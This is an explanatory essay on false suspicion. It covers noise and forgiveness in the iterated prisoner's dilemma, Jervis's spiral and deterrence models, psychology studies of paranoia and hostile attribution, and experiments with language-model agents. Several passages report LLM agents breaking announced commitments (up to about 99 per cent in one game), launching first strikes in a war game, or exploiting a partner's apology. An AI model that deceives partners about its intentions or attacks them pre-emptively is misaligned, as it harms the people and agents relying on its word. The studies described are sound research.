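An agent often has to respond to a suspect before it can be sure. Its response affects what it sees next, which can sustain a false suspicion in two ways. Suppose a friend doesn't wave to you, and you wrongly decide it was a snub. If you stop going to places where you might meet, you won't find out that you were wrong. If you snub your friend in return, your friend may start snubbing you, and you will seem to have been right.

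An agent that wrongly suspects an honest partner and avoids it gets no evidence to correct the mistake. If it wrongly trusts a cheat, it gets cheated and can learn from that. So even if it makes both mistakes equally often at first, its false suspicions will last longer. The DoM(2) receiver likewise never tested its false belief that its partner was random, so the belief lasted.

Provocation needs two players who respond to each other. Game theorists usually study it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where it is simple enough to calculate.

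### How one slip becomes a feud

In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. In a single round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but two players who keep cooperating earn three times as much as two who keep defecting.

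A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Two such players cooperate forever if neither makes a mistake. If one defects by accident, its partner retaliates in the next round, while the first player goes back to cooperating. The first player then retaliates in turn, and the two keep alternating defections. Each averages 2.5 points a round until another mistake either restores cooperation or leaves both defecting.

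Suppose each move has a 1 per cent chance of being reversed by accident. The second player copies the first player's opening move, the first player copies that copy, and so on. Any copy may be wrong, so after enough rounds the original move no longer matters and the latest copy is equally likely to be cooperation or defection. The second player's opening move starts a separate chain with its own accidents. The two players' moves in any round come from different chains, so in the long run all four outcomes are equally common. Each player then averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25 points a round.

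Making slips rarer only delays this. With a 1 per cent error rate, the chance that a player cooperates falls to about 75 per cent after 35 rounds, and with a 0.1 per cent rate the same fall takes about 350 rounds. Molander (1985) found in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit-for-tat does drastically worse even at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

Language-model agents may be much noisier than this. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares each model's play with the simple rule it most resembles, and finds that models depart from that rule in 7 to 21 per cent of rounds. Some of these departures are deliberate, such as a change of plan near the end of a game. But if accidents reversed even 10 per cent of moves, cooperation between two tit-for-tat players would fall to about 75 per cent within three rounds.

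In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested how noise affects strategies written by four language models, using the method from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025). Some simulated populations began with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral players, and others with an aggressive majority. The more successful kinds then spread until one had taken over. When noise reversed 10 per cent of moves, aggressive players took over more often from both starting points, for all 12 combinations of model and prompt. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the simplest prompt and equal starting numbers, the aggressive players' share of takeovers rose from 2 to 24 per cent. The strategies ran as fixed programs, so these results show that noise puts cooperative programs at a disadvantage, but they don't show that any model became suspicious.

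### Generosity and contrition

Molander's remedy is to sometimes cooperate unconditionally. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied a version called generous tit-for-tat in 1992. A player using it always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with a fixed probability, q, after its partner defects. A higher q ends feuds sooner, but if q is too high, partners can profit by defecting.

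To find the limit, suppose a partner defects once and then goes back to cooperating. It gains 2 points, because it earns 5 instead of 3. In the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − q, which would cost the partner 3 points. The defection doesn't pay as long as:

2 ≤ 3(1 − q), so q ≤ 1/3

A partner that defected in every round would earn 5 when forgiven and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4q. This exceeds the 3 it could earn by cooperating only if q is above 1/2, so the limit of 1/3 covers this case too. The calculation assumes that the partner values later rounds as much as the current one.

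When q is 1/3 and accidents reverse 1 per cent of moves, two generous players cooperate about 97 per cent of the time and average 2.97 points. If accidents reverse 10 per cent of moves, they still average 2.74.

In contrite tit-for-tat, a player who defects by accident accepts its partner's retaliation without retaliating in turn, and both then go back to cooperating. One slip therefore leads to exactly two rounds in which only one player cooperates. When both players use generous tit-for-tat, a slip leads to three such rounds on average.

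Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared these remedies in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using tournaments, simulations and theory. They found generosity highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise. Contrition restored cooperation even more effectively when the other players had adapted.

But contrition works only if the player who slipped knows that it did. Suppose one player mistakes its partner's cooperation for a defection. It retaliates and believes it was right to. Its partner, who has nothing to be contrite about, sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates in turn. The two then take turns defecting, just as ordinary tit-for-tat players would. False suspicion usually starts with this kind of misreading, so an agent that wants to avoid feuds needs some generosity even if all its partners are contrite.

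*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) shows a language-model agent both retaliating and forgiving. Two agents each chose a quantity, and both earned more if both kept it low. When the experimenters raised the opponent's quantity to 5.625, the agent raised its own to 5. When they then cut the opponent's to 2.5, the agent went back to 3.75, the cooperative level. Because the opponent's quantity had dropped well below 3.75, the test does not show whether the agent would have forgiven an opponent that only returned to the cooperative level.

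### What forgiveness loses against an exploiter

The table compares these strategies with three others. Pavlov repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 points and switches after earning 0 or 1. A grim trigger cooperates until its partner defects, then defects forever. The middle column is for games in which accidents reverse 1 per cent of moves, and the right-hand column is for games without accidents.

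| Strategy | Long-run average per round with a copy of itself | Total over 100 rounds with a partner that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 99 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2.97 | 66 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | about 2.98 | 99 |
| Pavlov | 2.95 | 50 |
| Grim trigger | 1.03 | 99 |
| Always defect | 1.03 | 100 |

Tit-for-tat and contrite tit-for-tat lose only one point to an exploiter, in the first round. Generous tit-for-tat also loses a third of a point in each later round. The exploiter earns about 2.33 points a round against it, less than the 3 it could have earned by cooperating, so a partner that wants points and understands the game has no reason to exploit a generous player. A spiteful partner or a simple program that cannot learn might still do so.

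Generosity is a poor policy where exploiters are common. According to the magazine Discover, Nowak and Sigmund found that generous players could not establish themselves without help from stricter ones, which later disappeared. An agent could likewise start strict in an unfamiliar market and become more generous if it met few exploiters. People seem to play somewhat flexibly too. In experiments described in Frozen Evolution, volunteers mostly played something like generous tit-for-tat or Pavlov, but also used information from several earlier rounds.

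### Testing a partner the agent has given up on

Avoidance and provocation can occur together. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against five fixed strategies. It saw only the last ten rounds. Against tit-for-tat, as defections on both sides piled up, the model increasingly concluded that its opponent always defected, and so it kept defecting. In almost half of the rounds against this opponent, its final identification of the strategy was wrong. In about 95 per cent of those cases, it had identified the strategy correctly earlier in the same round.

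This mistake is partly excusable because, as Das and Dube acknowledge, a tit-for-tat player and one that always defects have the same record after ten rounds of mutual defection. But the evidence could not justify confidence, yet the model expressed less confusion as the game went on, whether or not it was right. It could only have told the two opponents apart by cooperating and watching the response. Also, a player that always defects may just be selfish, so the experiment shows how distrust sustains itself but not that the model inferred malice.

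A test can be worthwhile even when suspicion is strong. Suppose 20 rounds remain and both players have been defecting. The agent could cooperate for two rounds to see whether its partner responds. If the partner always defects, the test lowers the agent's score by 2 points. If the partner is playing tit-for-tat, the agent earns nothing in the first round and 3 points in each of the other 19, for a total of 57 instead of the 20 it would earn by continuing to defect. The agent should therefore run the test unless it is more than about 95 per cent sure that its partner always defects.

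This test makes sense only if the agent can recover from a bad round. If cooperating alone meant losing 50 points, testing even a tit-for-tat partner would leave the agent with 7 points instead of 20. The agent would then need a smaller test, such as lending its partner a pencil before deciding whether to lend its savings.

### Spirals and deterrence between states

Governments face similar choices about rivals that may be planning to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two models in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, both states only want to be safe, but each one's weapons frighten the other. A government that knows its own weapons are defensive tends to assume that its rival knows this too. When the rival arms in response, the government sees no innocent explanation and arms further. In the deterrence model, the rival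 wants to expand and is looking for weakness, so a concession encourages it to demand more.

The spiral model implies that a government should reassure its rival, and the deterrence model implies that it should be firm. Arguments for the spiral model often draw on the outbreak of war in 1914, and arguments for deterrence on the appeasement of Hitler. As Jervis recognised, the models differ mainly over what the rival wants, which a suspicious government doesn't know. Seeing the rival build up arms doesn't settle the question, because a build-up is consistent with both models.

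Some forms of firmness make sense whether a rival is hostile or only afraid. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis argued that a state can make itself safer without threatening its rivals if defensive weapons differ from offensive ones. A fortress that cannot move discourages an aggressor and gives a frightened neighbour little reason to arm. Threats and offensive weapons are riskier. The deterrence model may recommend them, but if the rival is only afraid, they can create the hostility they were meant to prevent.

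Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), examined how a state can show that it is not a threat. Promises prove little, because an aggressor would make them too. A gesture is convincing if a state that wants security would make it but an aggressor would not, because the aggressor would be giving up too much. Kydd applied this to the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made large concessions, including unilateral cuts to Soviet forces in Europe.

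The prisoner's dilemma shows why such gestures must be large. Suppose you will play a partner twice. You cooperate in the first round, and will cooperate in the second only if your partner cooperated in the first. An exploiter that cooperates and then defects earns 3 and then 5, for a total of 8. One that defects in both rounds earns 5 and then 1, for a total of 6. Exploiters therefore do better by cooperating at first, so you can't tell from the first round which kind of partner you have. If the first round were worth three times as much, cooperating at first would earn an exploiter 14, and defecting at once would earn it 16. Cooperation would then be good evidence that your partner wasn't an exploiter.

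In this example, the first round must be worth more than twice as much as the second to expose an exploiter. A low-stakes test can therefore clear up a misunderstanding with an ordinary partner but will not catch a patient deceiver. Large gestures are also dangerous to make, so a state will make one only if it already has some trust in its rival.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) put language models in a simplified version of this situation. In each period, two agents chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. Each agent did best by attacking alone and worst by being attacked while doing nothing. Of 80 games, 65 per cent ended in an attack, nearly always in the first period. In about half of those, one agent attacked while the other did nothing. When the agents could send each other non-binding messages, only 42.5 per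 cent of games ended in an attack.

Some agents privately described their attacks as precautions. But the rules also rewarded attacking a peaceful partner, so the number of wars doesn't show how often agents attacked out of fear rather than greed. The first attack also ended the game, so these experiments could not show a spiral developing or an agent recovering from one.

### Comparing possible responses

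An agent has many options between ignoring a suspicion and retaliating.

| Response | How reversible it is | What it reveals about the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Gather more evidence | Fully, unless the partner does harm in the meantime | How it behaves when nothing provokes it |
| Run a cheap test | Almost fully | Whether it responds to what the agent does |
| Ask | Mostly, though the question may offend | Its explanation, which may include a fact the agent didn't know |
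| Warn | Partly, since the partner now knows that the agent suspects it | Whether it stops once it knows what the agent objects to |
| Limit exposure | Mostly, since the agent can restore access later | How it behaves when it has less to gain |
| Punish | Partly, since the agent can stop but cannot undo the harm | Little, since an innocent partner may also retaliate |
| Leave | Hardly, if the partner finds someone else | Nothing more |
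| Report to a third party | Hardly, since a withdrawn report may still affect the partner's reputation | What others know about it |

Under the threshold formula, a response that would do more harm to an innocent partner requires a higher probability of malice to justify it. Milder responses also still let the agent correct a mistake. A warning is especially useful when the partner may be negligent, because someone who skipped the instructions will probably apologise and change. But if the partner wants the agent to have less, the warning tells them what bothers it.

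This order is only a rough guide. An agent whose partner could empty its bank account should limit the partner's access before asking questions. It can then investigate without hurrying, and an innocent partner suffers only a delay. Reporting the partner to a third party can be mild if the third party investigates fairly and has evidence that the agent lacks. It is severe if the third party just passes the accusation on, because people who hear it from several sources may mistake one agent's suspicion for several independent ones.

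Asking an agent what it intends to do produces weaker evidence than it seems to. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often language models broke the commitments they announced in repeated games. A Llama model broke about 10 per cent of them in a game about sharing a common resource, and about 99 per cent in the El Farol game, where players decide whether to go to a bar that may be crowded. A partner's past honesty may therefore be a poor guide to whether it will keep its promises in a new situation.

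Agents can misjudge an apology by doubting a sincere one or trusting an empty one. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, told pairs of agents running the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had supposedly gone. The agents could then apologise before choosing their next moves. When Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised for defecting against a cooperative partner, it went on to cooperate 99 per cent of the time, but its partner cooperated only 46 per cent of the time. These partners were either too suspicious or willing to exploit an apology. After both sides had defected, Mistral Large 3 cooperated about 49 per cent of the time if it had apologised and 94 per cent if it had not.

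In a second experiment, Ufeoshi and colleagues let agents add compensation to an apology by taking over some of their partner's penalty points. When GPT-5.5 offered compensation after exploiting its partner, mutual cooperation followed in all 29 cases. Mistral offered compensation in all 30 cases, but its partner cooperated in only one. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.8 agents returned to mutual cooperation in 3 of 14 cases with compensation and 9 of 16 without it. The agents decided for themselves whether to offer compensation, so the comparison doesn't show what effect it had. Compensation also didn't affect later scores, which made it a weaker signal than the gestures Kydd had in mind.

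Other wording might have produced different results. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) warns that prompt instructions heavily influence how a model plays. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) therefore varies the agents' personas, the game's description and the format of the agents' memories while keeping the payoffs fixed. A designer choosing a response for a real system should run similar checks with the models that system will meet.

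### Permanent retaliation

A grim trigger, like the punishing policy of the ℵ-IPOMDP, is the most severe way to punish a partner without leaving. A calculating deceiver that defects once with 20 rounds to come gains 2 points but then loses 40, because it earns 1 point in each of those rounds instead of 3. If it knows about the trigger and believes the agent will carry out the threat, it does better by cooperating.

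The same threat cannot prevent accidents, because nobody chooses them. If accidents reverse 1 per cent of moves, two players with grim triggers will have their first accidental defection after about 50 rounds on average. If 50 rounds remain after that, each player loses about 100 points. An innocent partner also cannot repair the relationship. Once the partner realises that the agent will defect whatever the partner does, its best reply is to defect too, and its behaviour then looks the same as an exploiter's. Das and Dube's model, which tended to defect when it was unsure of its opponent, set off this kind of retaliation from opponents using a grim trigger.

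A shorter punishment can often deter just as well. A deceiver gains 2 points by defecting and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection, so two rounds of punishment make defecting unprofitable if the agent always notices. Each player then loses about 4 points to punishment after an accident, instead of 100. If the agent notices only one defection in ten, the punishment has to last more than ten rounds to have the same effect. Permanent retaliation makes most sense when cheating is very hard to detect and the agent almost never suspects innocent partners. An agent that often mistakes accidents for cheating should punish briefly and then give its partner a chance to cooperate again.

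## Measuring false suspicion in people

How long an agent should punish depends partly on how often it mistakes innocent partners for cheats. Psychologists have studied this error in people mainly with a money game and a questionnaire. Both measure how readily a person suspects others. Measuring how often those suspicions are wrong is harder, because researchers have to know what the other person intended.

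### Rating greed and malice separately

Raihani and Bell had participants rate the motives of a dictator, the player who divides the money in the Dictator Game. Participants used one slider to rate the dictator's desire to earn more and another to rate the desire to reduce the receiver's bonus. Both sliders ran from 1 to 100 and started at 50.

The 3,229 people in the study joined through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They first completed the Green Paranoid Thoughts Scale, which has 32 statements about being noticed or persecuted by other people. Participants rate each from 1 to 5, so totals run from 32 to 160. At least five days later, 1,274 of them played as receivers, and 1,123 watched someone else's game and rated that dictator. The others did not come back or failed questions about the rules.

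Each dictator could split 50 cents evenly or keep it all. In some games the money started with the dictator, who could give half away. In others it started with the receiver, and the dictator could take half or all of it.

Participants saw more self-interest than harmful intent, with average ratings of 72.5 and 20.5. The table converts the published coefficients into odds ratios, which show how many times greater the odds of a higher rating were. The first row compares people two standard deviations apart in paranoia. That is about 46 points on the scale, slightly less than the gap between the average participant, at 51, and the average patient with paranoid delusions, at 102.

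| Comparison | Odds of a higher harmful-intent rating | Odds of a higher self-interest rating |
|---|---|---|
| More paranoid rather than less paranoid participant | 2.3 times | 0.9 times (no clear effect) |
| Unfair rather than fair dictator | 1.8 times | 42 times |
| Taking rather than giving | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |

Participants reasonably treated keeping all the money as strong evidence of greed and weak evidence of malice. Paranoia had no clear overall effect on ratings of greed, so paranoid participants did not think worse of dictators in every respect.

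Paranoia raised harmful-intent ratings of fair dictators about as much as those of unfair ones, though Raihani and Bell had expected a larger effect for unfair dictators. They had also expected a larger effect for receivers than for observers, but paranoid participants suspected dictators of wanting to harm strangers just as much as they suspected them of wanting to harm the participants themselves. Raihani and Bell conclude that paranoia involves a negative view of other people in general, as well as a sense of personal threat.

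### Suspicion over several rounds

A receiver can learn little about a partner's motives from a single split. In *Paranoia, sensitization and social inference*, Barnby, Deeley and colleagues (2020) had British participants play six rounds with each of three partners and rate both motives after every round. Participants started each round with 10 pence. The fair partner always took half, the unfair partner always took everything, and the third took half or everything with equal probability. The researchers analysed data from 812 people in the first study and 885 others in the second.

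More paranoid participants again gave higher ratings for harmful intent but not for self-interest. For each standard deviation of paranoia, the odds of a higher harmful-intent rating rose by a little over 40 per cent in both studies. Over two standard deviations, the odds would about double, which is close to the result from the single-round game. The effect was small in points. When Barnby and colleagues pooled their data, each standard deviation of paranoia added about 2 points out of 100 to the rating for the fair partner and 3.5 for the unfair one.

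They also tested whether paranoid participants reached high ratings sooner. In the first study they did, with both fair and unfair partners, when "high" meant above 60. When it meant above the average for that partner, the result held only for the unfair partner in the first study and only for the fair partner in the second. It held for both in the pooled data. (The paper gives the pooled sample as 1,754, although the two studies add up to 1,697.)

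Someone whose ratings are a few points higher throughout will tend to cross any fixed threshold sooner, and someone who starts above it crosses it in the first round, so crossing sooner does not show that paranoid people become suspicious faster. The change between the first and last rounds is more informative. With the fair partner, harmful-intent ratings fell slightly more among paranoid participants, so they did respond to reassuring evidence.

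Across all participants, suspicion of the unfair partner grew over the six rounds. This makes sense if they expected a merely greedy partner to relent, but Barnby and colleagues did not ask them what they expected.

The order of the partners mattered more than paranoia did. Participants who began with a more unfair partner later rated the unfair partner's harmful intent an estimated 17 points lower. People seem to judge a partner partly by comparison with earlier ones, so a study that always presented the fair partner first would exaggerate how malicious the unfair one seemed. Barnby and colleagues randomised the order. They expected anxiety, worry and sensitivity to others' opinions to go with higher ratings of harmful intent, but found no sign of it.

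Careless answering might explain part of the link with paranoia. Anyone who chose the middle answer for all 32 statements would score 96, close to the average for patients. If that person also left the harmful-intent slider at 50, their rating would be more than twice the average in the single-round game. But in the multi-round studies, the average rating for the unfair partner was about 50, so untouched sliders would hardly have raised it. Paranoid participants still gave higher ratings in those studies, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

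### What paranoid players do

Suspicion affects other people mainly through what the suspicious person does. For *Conflict and cooperation in paranoia*, Raihani and Bell (2017) invited back people from their earlier sample, and 2,132 took part. This time, receivers in a Dictator Game could punish the dictator by paying 5 cents to take 15 cents from them. Receivers said in advance which donations they would punish, and 44 per cent were willing to punish at least one.

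Paranoid participants were more willing to punish, with odds about 1.6 times as high for each two standard deviations of paranoia. Those who punished were also willing to punish more generous donations. Many participants had rated dictators in the earlier study, so Raihani and Bell could use those ratings in an unplanned analysis. They found that suspicion explained part of the link between paranoia and punishment, but paranoia also predicted punishment directly.

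Earlier researchers had noticed that paranoid people cooperate less, and had put this down to distrust. Raihani and Bell reasoned that a distrustful proposer in an Ultimatum Game should offer more, to stop a hostile partner from rejecting the split. In a Dictator Game, where the partner can't respond, distrust should make no difference. Paranoid participants offered less in both games. Raihani and Bell suggest that these participants were more concerned with their own earnings.

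The Dictator Game is the better evidence for this because the recipient cannot reply, so fear of a reply cannot explain a low donation. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who expects a truly spiteful partner might see no point in offering more, since such a partner might reject a good offer too. A researcher who measured only cooperation could easily have recorded low donations in the Dictator Game as suspicion.

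### Explaining a slight

The main questionnaire is the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire (AIHQ), which has 15 short scenes in which something unpleasant happens to the reader. In one, the reader walks past a group of teenagers and hears them laugh. Five of the scenes are clearly deliberate, five are accidental and five are ambiguous.

*Retrieval of negative autobiographical memories is associated with hostile attributions* describes the procedure. Participants imagine themselves in each scene and write down why they think it happened. They then rate from 1 to 6 how far the other person acted on purpose, and from 1 to 5 how angry they would feel and how much they would blame the person. Finally, they write what they would do about it. A researcher scores the written explanation for hostility and the written reaction for aggression, both from 1 to 5. The blame index is the average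 of the participant's own three ratings.

People can act on purpose without wanting to harm anyone, so a high rating for intent can be correct even when nobody was hostile. Another questionnaire, used in *Is the association between childhood maltreatment and aggressive behavior mediated by hostile attribution bias?*, has a separate rating for each explanation. If a colleague bumps your arm and spills your coffee, you rate how likely it is that they wanted to burn you, wanted to make you look bad, were thinking about the meeting, or did it by accident. Someone who thinks the colleague was too busy to be careful can then say so without accusing them of malice.

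### Scoring the answers automatically

Written answers show what a participant suspects, but trained raters take a long time to score them. Some researchers therefore drop them. *The Evaluation Study for Social Cognition Measures in Japan* uses a version of the AIHQ with more self-rating and no outside raters. Lyu, Combs and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire*, kept the written answers and had language models score them.

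The researchers used answers from 85 adults with a traumatic brain injury and 85 healthy adults. They fine-tuned two older models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Flan-T5-Large, by training them further on half of these people's answers, which human raters had scored, and tested them on the other half. For hostility, GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores correlated at 0.93 with the average of two human raters' scores, and Flan-T5-Large's at 0.87. The human raters' scores correlated at 0.88 with each other.

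This comparison slightly favors the models, because an average of two raters is less noisy than either rater alone. A third human as reliable as the first two should correlate with their average at about 0.91. GPT-3.5-Turbo's correlation was slightly higher than that, and Flan-T5-Large's was slightly lower. Fine-tuning made the most difference to Flan-T5-Large, which correlated at only 0.48 without it.

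The fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo also reproduced the average hostility scores of the two groups.

| Scene | Brain injury, human raters | Brain injury, model | Healthy, human raters | Healthy, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 2.42 | 2.44 | 2.35 | 2.34 |
| Ambiguous | 1.97 | 1.98 | 1.69 | 1.68 |
| Accidental | 1.29 | 1.27 | 1.11 | 1.09 |

The model agreed less closely with human raters on answers from 144 undergraduates, which a different set of raters had scored. Its hostility scores correlated with the human ones at 0.71 to 0.77, depending on the type of scene, while the human raters agreed with each other at 0.80 to 0.90. Lyu and colleagues suggest that differences in the raters' training or in the participants could be responsible. A laboratory that adopts the method should therefore first score some of its own participants' answers by hand.

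Agreement was also weaker for healthy adults' answers to the accidental scenes, at 0.69 for the model and 0.72 between humans. Nearly everyone scores close to 1 on these scenes, so there is little variation to correlate. But a study of false suspicion depends on them, because they are the scenes where a hostile explanation is most clearly a mistake.

Automated scoring makes larger studies practical, and researchers can run the fine-tuned Flan-T5-Large on their own computers without sending patients' answers to a company. But the models learned to predict how hostile an explanation sounds to a trained rater, so researchers can't tell from the scores whether the explanation is right.

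### Hostile attribution in children

Researchers have used similar stories to study whether suspicion leads to aggression in children. *Hostile Attributional Bias and Aggressive Behavior in Global Context* (Dodge, Malone and colleagues, 2015) followed 1,299 children from 12 communities in nine countries for four years, starting when they were about eight. In the third year, interviewers read them ten stories. In one, another child bumps into you from behind and you land in a puddle in your new shoes. The children said whether the other child did it by accident or on purpose, and chose what they would do next.

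They answered "on purpose" 38.5 per cent of the time. When they did, they chose an aggressive response in 19.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.7 per cent when they thought it was an accident. The link appeared in all 12 communities. (The paper also gives an odds ratio of 1.46, which is hard to square with these percentages, since they imply a ratio of about 6.)

The link with everyday aggression was much weaker. Children's hostile-attribution scores correlated between 0.12 and 0.24 with their own and their mothers' ratings of their aggression. After Dodge and colleagues adjusted for earlier aggression, the scores still predicted the children's later self-ratings but did not clearly predict their mothers' ratings. Since the children supplied both the hostile-attribution scores and the self-ratings, part of the link between them may reflect how the children answer questions. Earlier aggression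 also predicted later hostile attribution, perhaps because children who pick fights come to expect hostility, and that expectation may be accurate.

Rates of hostile attribution differed widely between communities, with children in Jinan, China, giving the hostile answer 17 per cent of the time and children in Zarqa, Jordan, 54 per cent. Dodge and colleagues found that these differences statistically accounted for part of the difference in aggression between communities. Manila was one exception. Children there had the second-lowest rate of hostile attribution, at 29 per cent, but they and their mothers reported relatively high levels of aggression.

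Other studies give further reason for caution. In *Social Information Processing and Aggressive Behavior in Early Childhood*, a study of children in Brazil, just over two-thirds of four-year-olds attributed hostile intent, but they were no more aggressive than the others at six or seven. The researchers had asked directly whether a character was mean, which may have prompted some children to agree. *Attributional and attentional bias in children with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits* found no more hostile attribution in children who had only conduct problems than in typically developing children.

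### Why these scores are not error rates

Nobody can say how many of the children's hostile answers were wrong, because the stories leave the other child's intention open. The same is true of the AIHQ's ambiguous scenes. A high score shows that someone is more suspicious than other people, but if most people are too trusting, the suspicious person may be more accurate.

Suppose 20 per cent of such bumps are deliberate in one school and 60 per cent in another. Children who always pick the likelier explanation would say "accident" every time in the first school and "on purpose" every time in the second. They would score 0 per cent in the first and 100 per cent in the second, although both groups had judged their surroundings correctly. The large differences that Dodge and colleagues found between communities could therefore reflect bias, experience or both. Raihani and Bell acknowledge a similar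 problem with adults. They did not ask about past trauma, so they could not tell unfounded fears from reactions to real harm.

The unfair dictators present the same difficulty. Some may have wanted the receiver to get nothing, but the researchers did not record their motives, so a high rating of harmful intent could be a false alarm in one game and correct in another.

Ratings of fair dictators come closest to measuring false alarms. These dictators could have left the receiver with nothing but didn't, so they can hardly have wanted to reduce the receiver's bonus. Receivers still gave them average harmful-intent ratings of 24 and 21 in the two multi-round studies. Paranoia raises these ratings, which is the best evidence from the game that paranoid people are more suspicious of the innocent.

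An average rating of 24 does not mean that 24 per cent of fair partners were falsely accused. Participants might have seen malice as a small part of the motive, or thought there was some chance that it was the whole motive. Many may have left the slider near the middle. A researcher could count every rating above 60 as an accusation, but the false-alarm rate would then depend on that choice. The fair partners in the multi-round game also took half of the money that participants had been told was theirs, which is less innocent than giving half away.

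### Designs with a known answer

The simplest way to measure false suspicion is to give participants a story whose writer has decided whether the harm was intended. Raihani and Bell describe an experiment by Freeman and colleagues that used two versions of a harmful event, one intentional and one unintentional, with the same consequences. Highly paranoid people were more likely than others to see intent and blame in the unintentional version, but less likely to see them in the intentional one. They seem to have been worse at telling the two versions apart, since a greater readiness to accuse should have raised both figures.

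The AIHQ's deliberate and accidental scenes allow a similar comparison. In the table above, the people with brain injuries scored significantly higher than healthy adults on the accidental scenes but not on the deliberate ones. Some studies leave out both kinds of scene. *Relationship of neurocognitive ability, perspective taking, and psychoticism with hostile attribution bias*, for example, analysed only the five ambiguous scenes.

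A drawback of stories is that nothing is at stake. Freeman and colleagues suggested that paranoid people might respond differently if they were involved themselves. In the Dictator Game, which involves real money, paranoia did raise suspicion of both fair and unfair dictators. But being involved can't be the whole explanation, because paranoid observers were as suspicious as paranoid receivers. The results also can't be compared directly, because the intentional story contains real malice and an unfair split may not.

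Scripted partners combine real stakes with more control. Barnby and colleagues knew which rule each partner followed, and *D2/D3 dopamine supports the precision of mental state inferences* uses the same three rules. With these scripts, researchers can check whether participants predict the next split correctly, and they have a consistent record for fitting computational models. The scripts don't establish a partner's motive, because a greedy person and a spiteful person would both follow the rule "always take everything."

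A researcher could settle this by programming the motive. Each program would always keep 50 cents and decide only whether the participant gets 25 cents or nothing. A greedy program keeps the same amount either way, so it chooses by coin flip. A spiteful program always leaves the participant with nothing. Participants know these rules and that one program in five is spiteful. Out of 100 programs, all 20 spiteful ones and about 40 of the 80 greedy ones will leave the participant with nothing, so a participant who gets nothing should put the chance of spite at one in three.

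Researchers can separate biased belief from caution by asking participants both for this probability and whether they would pay a few cents to change partners. A single rating or act of punishment cannot separate the two. Researchers can also count false alarms and misses, because the program's type is on record. The main doubt is whether people reason about a program's spite as they do about a person's.

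With human partners, researchers could record motives by asking dictators privately why they made their choice. This would have been easy to add to both dictator-game studies, since every participant later played as dictator. But few may admit to spite, so giving them a second choice would be more convincing. After a dictator has kept all 50 cents, the experimenter could offer to pay the receiver 25 cents at no cost to the dictator. A dictator who agrees was probably just greedy, while one who refuses may have wanted the receiver to get nothing.

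Such a study would need many dictators. If 2 per cent of them were spiteful, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 spiteful dictators, too few to measure misses well, and about 980 others, enough to measure false alarms well.

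## Measuring false suspicion in language models

Researchers can run a language model through the same scene thousands of times with small changes, which they can't do with a person. In a direct comparison, language models saw less malice than people did, although those who worry about suspicion in these models usually assume they will see too much.

### A whistleblower's motives

Wu and Shi used a story set in a clinic. Dr Bauer learns that a colleague, Dr Schmitt, is billing an insurer for services that nobody provided. Dr Bauer then either tells no one or reports the fraud to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. On a scale from 1 to 6, readers rate 12 statements about why Dr Bauer acted this way, three for each of four motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm.

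The human ratings came from two earlier samples of 125 and 742 people. Wu and Shi gave the same story to Gemma 4 12B, an open-weights model, and to four Claude models: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Each model answered as 200 simulated people per version of the story, with ages, genders and student status drawn to resemble the human sample. The table shows how much the models' ratings differed from people's when Dr Bauer reported the fraud.

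| Motive | Gemma | Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | About the same for the compliance office, 0.60 to 1.36 higher otherwise | Within 0.4, but 0.47 to 1.21 higher for the newspaper |
| Concern for others | 0.87 to 1.16 higher | 0.59 to 1.59 higher |
| Self-interest | 0.87 to 1.24 lower | 0.10 to 1.46 lower |
| Intent to harm | 0.47 to 0.97 lower | 0.08 to 1.71 lower |

Gemma's ratings were sometimes uncharitable. When Dr Bauer stayed silent, it rated all four motives lower than people did, including the two good ones. Like people, it rated intent to harm highest when Dr Bauer went to the newspaper.

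The difference was larger when nobody mentioned malice first. In an earlier study, 201 people read a similar story about Stephan, an insurance employee whose colleagues gave customers misleading advice, and explained his behaviour in their own words. Depending on what Stephan did, 8.5 to 16.3 per cent of them said he wanted to harm, embarrass or get back at his colleagues. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version of the story, and 0 to 1 per cent of its completions gave such a motive.

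When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge, that figure rose to between 55 and 93 per cent. A sentence of similar length about Stephan moving an armchair left it at 0 to 7 per cent. Gemma can therefore attribute malice, but it rarely does so without a reason in the text.

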